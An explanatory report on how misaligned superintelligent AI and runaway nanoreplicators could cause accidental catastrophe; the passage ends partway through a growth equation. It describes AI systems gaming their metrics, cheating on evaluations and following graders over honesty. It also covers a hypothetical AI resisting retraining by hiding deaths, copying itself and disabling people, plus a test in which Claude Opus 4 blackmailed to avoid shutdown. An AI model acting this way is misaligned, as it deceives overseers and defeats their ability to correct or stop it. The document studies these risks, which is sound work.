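# Accidents from Advanced AI and Nanotechnology: How They Could Happen and What Careful Examination Can Prevent

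## Which accidents are meant, and why these two stand out

A technological accident is serious harm caused by a technology and not intended by anyone who built or released it. Most are local, such as a chemical leak or reactor meltdown that kills people and leads engineers elsewhere to change how they work. Writers on the long-term future also discuss accidents that might end human civilization or permanently cripple it, and two have held their attention for decades. One is an artificial intelligence, far more capable than any human expert, that acts against people because its developers made a mistake in creating it. The other is an escape of microscopic machines that keep copying themselves, using whatever material is around them.

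Nobody has built such machines, so everything written about their escape is theory, based on calculations from physics and chemistry and on analogies with living things. The AI in the story is also hypothetical, but weaker, related systems are in daily use, and researchers can run experiments on them.

### Terms

Misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose with a technology, while an accident is harm that nobody intended. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, as a form of pest control, unintentionally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. It would have been an accident if the strain had escaped and wiped out a continent's wild mice, but misuse if a terrorist had used the published research to make and release a deadlier human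 virus.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The idea comes from Bostrom, whose wording covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life" and so could include machines, but this report applies it only to humans. A conventional world war, however terrible, would not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild. A large enough asteroid impact could qualify, and so could some outcomes in which nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live on, even prosperously, but permanently lose their say in where civilization goes.

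Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. To get enough computing power, it rebuilds the solar system as one enormous computer, and the person who asked dies in the process. The usual name for this failure is misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its developers intended. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article on a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, reports that only about 6% thought superintelligence had already arrived in October 2026.

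The calculating machine is hostile in the sense used throughout this text, meaning that it acts against human survival or interests, whatever the cause. The word describes conduct and does not imply that the machine feels hatred or anything else. Sienicki and Sienicki use "hostility" in the everyday sense, for an attitude, and argue that catastrophe does not require it because a poorly specified objective is enough. They regard "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, because the damage a system can do depends on its abilities, the actions open to it, the people using it and the safeguards around it.

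A replicator is a machine that builds copies of itself from materials around it. Bacteria do this in nature. A factory robot that assembles other robots from delivered parts does not count, because it stops when the deliveries stop. The replicators that worry people would be made by molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects by using nanoscale machinery to place molecules one by one. Bostrom imagines robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter. Gray goo is the popular name for a scenario where runaway replicators consume living matter. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calls it global ecophagy, roughly "eating the environment".

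Examination covers all checking before release: calculation, design review, contained trials, testing and independent audit. For example, before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculating whether it could counts as examination, even though nobody has detonated anything yet. Pre-release testing is narrower. It means running and observing a finished or nearly finished system before others may use it.

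### What ordinary accidents lack

Bostrom lists Chernobyl and Bhopal, along with earthquakes, droughts and epidemics, among the disasters that shaped human attitudes to danger. Events like these have happened many times, and people learned to manage them by trial and error. Even the worst did not change the long-term fate of the species. Accidents from advanced AI and nanotechnology differ from these disasters in ways that undermine learning by trial and error.

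An industrial accident starts with a limited stock of whatever does the harm. The plant at Bhopal held a fixed amount of gas, which spread and thinned once it escaped. A replicator makes more replicators, so the danger grows with time after the release. An AI is software, which is easy to copy. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from a research group at Oxford, lists duplicability among the advantages a general AI would have over people, along with fast communication and the ability to coordinate many copies on one goal. An AI could also extend its reach without copying itself, by gaining control of more computers, money or equipment.

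A cause that grows in this way may, but need not, do harm that nobody can undo. Writers on these risks often jump from a very bad event to an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps in between: a hazardous process must have real effects in the world, the effects must spread, attempts to intervene must fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilization must follow, and then preservation and recovery must fail as well. Each step needs its own argument and evidence. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt to almost anything. A replicator spill that ruined one region and then ran out of usable material would be a dreadful accident but not an existential one.

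Trial and error fails when the harm is irreversible, because there may be no chance to learn from the first error. Aviation became safe through a long series of crashes, each followed by an investigation and a repair, but that method can't work for an accident that leaves no one to investigate it. The Future of Humanity Institute adds that past frequencies don't help either. An insurer can count house fires, but no gray goo accident has ever happened, and that would be true whether the danger was large or negligible. Judgments about such risks therefore involve some speculation, and the work of prevention has to happen before release.

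A partial exception is a small failure that comes first and that people survive, since it can serve as a warning. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, asked its forecasters about AI catastrophes in 2026, some expected lesser disasters to lead to protective rules before anything reached the largest scale, while others doubted it. AI systems of many strengths are already in use, so lesser failures are likely. A similar warning is harder to imagine for a replicator able to live in the wild, because one that escaped and multiplied would already be the accident.

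Engineered viruses also copy themselves and could do irreversible harm, but humanity has fought epidemics throughout its history. It has never had to contain a runaway replicator or an AI that outthinks everyone.

### How likely specialists think they are

Bostrom's 2002 paper contains an early attempt to rank the two accidents by probability, along with other "bangs", his term for relatively sudden disasters that extinguish intelligent life through an accident or a deliberate act. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth, and accidental gray goo sixth. Asteroids came tenth. Bostrom ranked accidental gray goo below the deliberate release of the same replicators because responsible engineers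 have many ways to prevent the accident, whereas a malicious person would leave the precautions out.

He did not assign probabilities to individual items, and he offered their order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. He gave only one overall figure, saying it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%.

Numbers for the separate risks came six years later. At a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Usefully, they asked about nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately. These are some of the median answers:

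| Cause of death, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The median for extinction from a nanotechnology accident was a tenth of the median for extinction from nanotechnology weapons. Only in the AI row are the last two figures equal. Respondents may have thought that a superintelligence able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone else too, though medians of separate answers cannot prove that anyone reasoned this way. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

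Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with a grain of salt. The survey was informal, the respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The ranking, the survey and the Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief all suggest that specialists who worry about nanotechnology worry mostly about what people would do with it. The brief treats nanoscale manufacturing as a threat to arms control and a possible cause of an arms race. It does not discuss runaway replicators, though it does warn of accidents during the development of AI. But all three sources are old and come from one small circle. Bostrom wrote the ranking, helped to run the survey, and co-wrote the brief while he was the institute's director.

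Concern about AI is much more widespread, and it has grown. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the fourth and latest round. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analyzed 1,580 of them. The answers date from December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026. Respondents put the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

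*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites, for comparison, a survey from a year earlier in which 1,321 researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Concern rose over that year, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when a modest share of respondents change their minds.

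The answers also vary widely. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the lower quartile of this survey was 1% and the upper quartile 25%, and takes this as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. That seems right as a description, and it would be a mistake to treat 10% as a measurement like the failure rate of jet engines. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience, who had chosen to come and hear about existential risk from AI, gave a mean of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question. The AI Impacts survey may be biased in another direction, since researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented in the sample.

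More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the second case, the estimate for catastrophes of that size from any cause was 15%. The agreement with the AI Impacts median is partly a coincidence, because the two questions cover different outcomes. Unlike this question, the AI Impacts one includes a loss of control that kills no one but excludes a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild.

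Other estimates are much higher, but they usually count less severe outcomes too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* consulted 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, so a sufficiently expensive software failure would qualify.

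All of these AI figures cover more than accidents. A respondent who feared that a dictator would use AI to seize power permanently could give AI Impacts an estimate of 25% while thinking misalignment unlikely. Playtech reports that most researchers in the Cybernews poll saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, though 30% also found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to read the general estimates as upper limits on what the same people would say about accidents.

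### Where accident and misuse run together

In principle, the two kinds of harm are distinguished by whether someone intended the harm that actually happened. The distinction is harder to apply when people build a dangerous system on purpose but release it by mistake.

If a state makes replicators as a weapon and the sealed store holding them fails, the resulting destruction is an accident by the definition above. The engineers designed the replicators to destroy things, but nobody intended this destruction. The accident would be far worse than one a civilian laboratory would be likely to have. A civilian designer can make a replicator depend on an ingredient that does not exist in the wild. That limitation might make a weapon useless, so a weapon's designer would have a reason to leave it out, and nothing would then stop the escaped replicators. Bostrom compares this with nuclear technology.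 States could in principle have built only reactors, which cannot destroy the planet, but they also built large arsenals and kept them ready to fire at short notice, which created a standing risk of accidental war. He expected military uses to push nanotechnology in the same direction.

Misuse and accident can also mix in AI. A developer might train a system to break into an enemy's computer networks, and a mistake in its instructions might lead it to break into everyone's. Safeguards against misuse do little to prevent accidents, and vice versa. Screening out malicious users does not correct faulty goals, and a malicious user can still do harm with a system that has well-chosen goals and works exactly as intended. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the two pathways separately, while allowing that they can interact.

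The hardest case to classify is one that Bostrom mentions in passing. A government may find it useful to make its own weapons or control systems somewhat unsafe, so that rivals back down for fear of a disaster that neither side wants. If the disaster then happens, it counts as an accident because nobody intended it, even though the government deliberately raised the risk.

These mixed cases also affect how to read the 2008 survey. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about people "killed by molecular nanotech weapons", which literally includes people killed when such a weapon leaks. A respondent who read it that way would have counted leaked weapons under the 5% and kept the 0.5% for replicators built for peaceful purposes.

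## How a superintelligent AI could turn hostile by accident

Whatever goals an AI has come from its training, rather than being written line by line by its developers. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the system attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more common. The resulting system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it steers toward some outcome in many different circumstances, whether or not it wants anything.

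Hostility could come out of this process even if everyone involved meant well and the training seemed to succeed. An imaginary case shows how.

### One accident from beginning to end

Suppose a health ministry hires a company to build an AI to end tuberculosis. The developers want fewer people to fall ill, but they can't measure that directly, so they give the AI a higher score when fewer new cases are recorded in the ministry's database.

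The count of recorded tuberculosis cases falls when fewer people catch the disease, but it also falls when clinics test fewer people or lose their records. In training, however, the system practices in a simulator where it can only choose treatments and every sick person appears in the database, so it can lower the count only by curing people.

The system learns a goal that fits this signal, but several goals fit it. "Cure people", "keep the count low" and "get a high score" all lead to the same choices in the simulator and earn the same marks, so training cannot favor the goal the developers intended. Suppose the system comes out of training with the goal "keep the count low". So far, its developers are right to see it as a superb planner of treatments.

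The ministry is pleased and gives the system authority over clinic budgets and the database itself. The company keeps training it, which makes the system more capable but doesn't change its goal. The early version chose treatments because it could do nothing else. A stronger version works out that closing laboratories in the worst districts lowers the count faster than any drug. A superintelligence could also work out that the count will stay at zero forever if there are no people left to diagnose.

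Doctors eventually notice patients dying of a disease that has almost vanished from the database, and the ministry decides to retrain the system. A capable system can predict that testing will then resume and the count will rise. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of keeping the count near zero if it stays as it is, and a 5% chance if the ministry retrains it. Trying to prevent the retraining, even with only a one-in-ten chance of success, raises the overall chance from 5% to 14%, and its goal includes no penalty for trying. The system might hide the deaths, copy itself onto computers outside the ministry's control, or disable the people who could stop it. By then it is hostile, even though its goal is the same one it had in the simulator.

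The same calculation can favor obedience for a while. If a failed attempt to resist would bring tighter controls, and a better opportunity is likely to come later, then cooperating in the meantime is the best way to raise the count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the common term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that seemed aligned in training becomes capable enough to act on different priorities.

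As people often object, such a clever machine would probably realize what the ministry meant, but knowing what someone meant is different from pursuing it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar is skeptical of the danger, but in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) he describes a human parallel. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex led to offspring, yet people who understand this still use contraception.

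Any step in this chain of events might not happen. Training may produce the goal the developers hoped for, or the ministry may keep the database out of the system's reach. The system may also have no goal beyond its current task, in which case being retrained tomorrow would not interfere with its goals. The story describes how an accident could happen, but is not by itself a reason to think one likely.

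### Three different mistakes

In the tuberculosis story, the developers stated the goal wrongly. They asked for a low count, and the system produced one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a starker example, in which a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. Grey and Segerie call this kind of failure specification gaming. The remedy is a better signal. The ministry could send survey teams to test a random sample of the population, and the developers could score the system on the results.

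Even then, the system could learn the wrong goal from an accurate training signal. If the survey and the database agree in every training run, a system that aims at the database still gets a perfect score. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization and have seen it on a small scale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. It also describes a program for finding pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture. Varying the coin's position during training would have helped the game-playing AI, while a more accurate score would not have.

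Ordinary software and operating errors are a separate source of risk. A programmer might type a minus sign instead of a plus, so that training rewards the system for every new case of tuberculosis. Or a technician might connect the system to real hospitals, believing that it is still running in the simulator. Agar's example is a floor-cleaning robot with a glitch that makes it ram human-sized objects. People usually notice errors like these quickly. Even the minus sign would probably be caught in the simulator, where the number of cases would soar. The worrying errors are those that leave a system's ability intact and have no visible effect until after release.

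Each mistake needs its own remedy. Reading the code carefully may catch the minus sign, but it cannot reveal a wrongly learned goal, because the goal is not written in the code. The survey teams do not help prevent the technician's mistake either.

### Why different goals favor the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a system with an ordinary goal, such as playing chess, could end up fighting the people in charge of it. Unless its designers take special care, he wrote, a chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off and will try to get more resources, without regard for others. It would do so because it can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they come from pursuing a goal at all and appear unless something counteracts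 them.

Bostrom developed the same idea in *Superintelligence*, calling it instrumental convergence. Final goals can differ without limit, but staying in operation, keeping the current goal, becoming more capable and gaining resources help with nearly all of them. Someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to start a war both begin by raising money. Similarly, the chess robot and the tuberculosis system have unrelated goals, yet both do better with more computers and with nobody able to interrupt them.

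People can get in the way of such a system because they can shut it down. They also use land, energy and materials that it could use. Agar quotes Bostrom: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

How far this applies depends on the goal. Sienicki and Sienicki write that resources and continued operation could become valuable as means to an end, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. A second data center would be almost useless to a system that only has to translate one letter, while a system that has to keep a count at zero forever can always use more protection. The argument is therefore strongest for long, open-ended projects, which many companies would also like to hand over to AI.

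### What training does to current models

Researchers can test parts of this story on existing systems, mainly the early part, in which training produces an unintended goal. Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and at OpenAI, looked for one such goal, winning the grader's approval. Behavior alone does not normally reveal this goal, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

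To test whether a model follows the grader, the researchers took saved versions from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies behave differently, each leaning toward what its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

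Many of the tests concerned matters of taste in programming, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is correct. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while the balance between the other authorities changed little. Another test involved honesty. The model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

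| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% beside the late version's 9% suggests that the model's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. Someone who saw only the 9% would have taken the model to be honest. In a further experiment, Højmark and colleagues measured the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference in an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. It was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

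They limit their claims to the kinds of task they tried, which were mostly programming, and the o3 versions had not been through the safety training that normally precedes release. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little of the relevant training, but the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning automatically produces grader-following.

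Training can spread a trait that no developer set out to reward, such as attention to the grader, if the trait happens to accompany high scores. For example, a model might reason about its grader in 20% of its attempts and succeed in 60% of those, compared with 50% of the others. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the share that involve the grader rises to about 23% after one round and about 61% after ten. Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. With reward in place of reproduction, the first round's change in the example is 0.016 divided by 0.52, or about 3 percentage points.

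*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to AI. In a small simulation, the researchers rewarded actions only for their quality. They added a trait that did not affect reward and varied its correlation with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and became less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not create it.

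In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is because training reinforces a trick for one kind of puzzle only when that puzzle comes up, while working out what the grader rewards can help on any task. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, also implies that enough variety in training will make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

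If that is right, wrongly learned goals are harder to prevent. Varied training is the standard fix for an AI like the one that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin, but it may also encourage a model to aim at satisfying its grader, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets the highest score in every environment the developers add.

Cheating is the most visible symptom. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures for many models on how often, across 25 scenarios, an agent exploited a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes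 tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because working agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and at 4.1% the chance is over 98%. The spread between models suggests that developers can do a great deal about cheating. But we can't tell from a low rate why a model refrains. It may have learned to do the task, or it may have learned that graders now punish cheating, and these could lead to very different behavior when no grader is present.

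It is unclear whether a model that learns to cheat will go on to do anything worse, and two experiments at Anthropic point in different directions. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive its users and sabotaged code for the safety study. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced the wider misbehavior, perhaps because the model then had no reason to link cheating with wrongdoing in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues, who trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded work but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist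 plot. It stopped refusing such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see a grader.

The second result is mildly reassuring about today's assistants, but less so about a future system that manages long, automatically scored projects, because it might treat most of its work as graded.

There is much less evidence for the last step, effective resistance to correction. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, but breaking in is easier than staying in when people are determined to remove you. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combined overreach with deception and none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the logs. Those agents appear to be far from able to survive a serious attempt to shut them down. The claim that a superintelligence could do so is therefore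 based on the argument about means and on extrapolation from weaker systems.

### Objections and replies

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that machines will have a survival instinct only if someone builds it in. Humans have one, they say, because evolution gave it to them, and machines did not evolve that way.

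In a public exchange the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the robot scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the chance that someone switches it off on the way is *p*, its expected score is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the switch without otherwise reducing its chance of success, its expected score rises to 1. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch whenever *p* is above zero, even without an instinct for self-preservation. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once the coffee had arrived, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.

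By this point both accepted that a badly chosen goal could make a machine protect itself, but they disagreed about how easily designers can avoid choosing one. A later experiment partly supports each side. Palat, in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?*, reports on a 2025 test in which Claude Opus 4 read company emails revealing that a fictional executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic found blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios, although nobody had built in a wish to survive. Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and it says that newer models no longer behave this way. So a machine can acquire something like a survival drive by imitating human writing, which LeCun's argument leaves out, but its developers were apparently able to train it away.

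Agar accepts more of Bostrom's argument than LeCun does. He grants that people could probably do little if a superintelligence set out to exterminate humanity, but he denies that progress in AI is likely to produce such a machine. He thinks we can reasonably expect to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence because we know where the solution will come from. He compares it to building an electric car with a range of 600 kilometers, which nobody could do in 2016 but which only required battery makers to continue what they were doing. He contrasts this with capturing a live *Tyrannosaurus*, which no existing technology suggests a way to do.

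Agar's main reason is that AI will gain the ability to act in the world gradually. He expects the first artificial agents to be clumsy. If a machine for cancer research somehow forms the goal of giving people cancer, it will start by recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and someone will notice. Developers will have many chances to correct such agents as they grow more capable, much as parents correct children, but developers can also rewrite the code that causes the problem. Later, a community of well-behaved AIs can restrain any that turn out badly. Agar thinks the risk is low enough for the benefits to justify it, though not necessarily zero, just as the benefits of jogging justify a brief rise in the risk of a heart attack.

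Much of this has held up. Agents did arrive gradually, their misbehavior has often been easy to see, and developers have corrected some of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model that OpenAI trained on a modest amount of material rewarding traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including some in fields the training had not covered. Agar's claim that progress in AI will itself bring the solution also has some support. In August 2026, according to the German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, Anthropic reported that an automated system had reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior it worked on by searching the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and keeping what worked. Those were ten narrow failures, each with its own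 benchmark, and success on them is still some way from solving the control problem.

Agar's argument is weakest where it relies on developers fixing the offending code. A trained network has no line of code for ramming people, so developers have to train against the behavior they see and hope that the goal changes with it. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change only what a model believes graders reward in a particular setting. Corrections made during Agar's clumsy period are useful if they still hold once the system is no longer clumsy, but nobody can check that in advance. Agar also argues only that an AI is unlikely to form the goal of exterminating people. The tuberculosis system never forms that goal, so his argument does not rule out that case.

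Timing also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if AI abilities grow faster than human ones, though a wider gap may still be safe if the margin was large to begin with. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so this comparison helps frame the question of timing but can't answer it. It does show that Agar has to assume the solution will arrive before anyone needs it. A late solution might be useless, unlike a late battery, which loses its makers some sales.

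In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will keep improving quickly but that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing divide between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and running a country's clinics is much more open-ended than proving a theorem. Both points are reasons to expect more time before the ministry hands over its budgets and database. Real ministries are slow to do such things, and each delay is a chance to discover that the count no longer matches the actual amount of illness.

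Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies best to access that people grant. A system that gains access by deceiving its operators or breaking into computers doesn't have to wait for an institution's approval, and the convergence argument gives a reason to expect this behavior from a capable system with the wrong goal. Some institutions also move quickly. An AI company can give a new model wide powers over the company's own research long before any hospital uses it. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. If it does, slow adoption elsewhere would offer less protection.

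Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, argues in *ASI Existential Risk* (2025) that the usual discussion focuses on the wrong danger, and that the fundamental problem is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not the machine escapes control. An AI that understands nature well enough to produce new medicines could also produce new weapons. Aligning it perfectly with its user would not prevent harm if that user wanted to kill people.

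Much of Nielsen's concern is about misuse. Training a system to refuse to help a murderer, as a supporter of alignment research might suggest, prevents this only until somebody builds a system that does not refuse. Nielsen's point also applies to accidents. Well-meaning people could ask an obedient superintelligence for a powerful new technology, build it exactly as instructed, and release something with dangers that neither they nor the system had predicted.

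## How self-replicating nanomachines could spread, and how fast

Self-replicating nanomachines are the classic example of something that well-meaning people might build exactly as designed and then be unable to recall. Scientists disagree about whether they can be built, but the calculations of how fast they would spread are still worth following, because heat, wind and raw materials would limit even a machine that nobody has yet designed.

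### The machine in Drexler's warning

Ordinary chemistry mixes vast numbers of molecules and lets them collide at random. Molecular manufacturing would instead hold reactive molecules and bring them together so that each bond forms at a chosen point. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book's central device is the assembler, a programmable nanoscale machine that would position the molecules. An assembler is itself made of molecules, so with the right instructions it could build another one.

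*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, reprints Drexler's arithmetic. A replicator that contains a billion atoms and places a million atoms per second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium does in good conditions. Working alone, it would build 36 copies in ten hours, but the copies also build copies, so the population would double 36 times, to about 69 billion.

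In Drexler's example, the replicators multiply in a bottle of chemicals and stop when the chemicals run out. He warned about replicators that could live outside the bottle. He imagined artificial plants that crowd out real ones and cover the land with inedible leaves. He also imagined tough artificial bacteria that blow about like pollen, consume anything organic and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that Drexler later argued molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines.

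### What a runaway replicator would need

A replicator in the open would have to find or carry everything that a factory normally supplies: material, energy, transport, instructions and protection from the weather. The first systematic attempt to put numbers on this came in April 2000 from Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. ("Biovorous" means feeding on living things.)

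The material would be mostly carbon, because the best-studied designs use stiff, diamond-like structures. Rock contains roughly a thousandth as much carbon as living matter, and almost no usable energy. Natural radioactivity in the crust yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic meter, while typical nanomachine designs need at least 100,000 watts per cubic meter. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, so the scenario has replicators consuming the biosphere rather than the rest of the planet.

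The machine would need a description of itself to use as instructions, and a computer to carry them out. Freitas estimates that two molecular arms, a simple computer and the other essentials would take at least 70 million atoms, which together would weigh about as much as the smallest cell that can live independently. A machine that small couldn't fly much faster than the wind carries it.

Surviving outdoors may be the hardest requirement. Ultraviolet light breaks chemical bonds, and a machine with so few atoms has none to spare. Freitas's calculation for an airborne replicator gives a sphere 275 nanometers in radius with a graphite shield 215 nanometers thick, so the shield takes up about 99% of its volume. A replicator on the ground would have to digest wood, leaves, shell and bone, whereas each kind of bacterium can digest only a limited range of materials under a limited range of conditions.

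Freitas therefore thinks an omnivorous replicator is very unlikely to arise purely by accident. It would take a long, deliberate effort, or experiments intended to create artificial life. A factory machine that malfunctioned would not suddenly be able to survive in a forest. The more plausible accident is the escape of a machine designed to survive in the wild, such as the leaking weapon considered earlier.

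The exception is replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material. Freitas thinks these could pose the greatest near-term risk, and he gives tire rubber and the tar in asphalt as examples. Tires roll over roads everywhere, so they would also spread the machines. Someone could plausibly build such a machine for a civilian purpose, such as getting rid of scrap tires. But all the world's road asphalt weighs only about 0.6% as much as its living matter, and losing that asphalt would be an economic disaster rather than an existential catastrophe.

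### Two hours on paper

In the simplest model, every replicator builds at a steady rate and each new part starts work at once. The total mass then grows as

M = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

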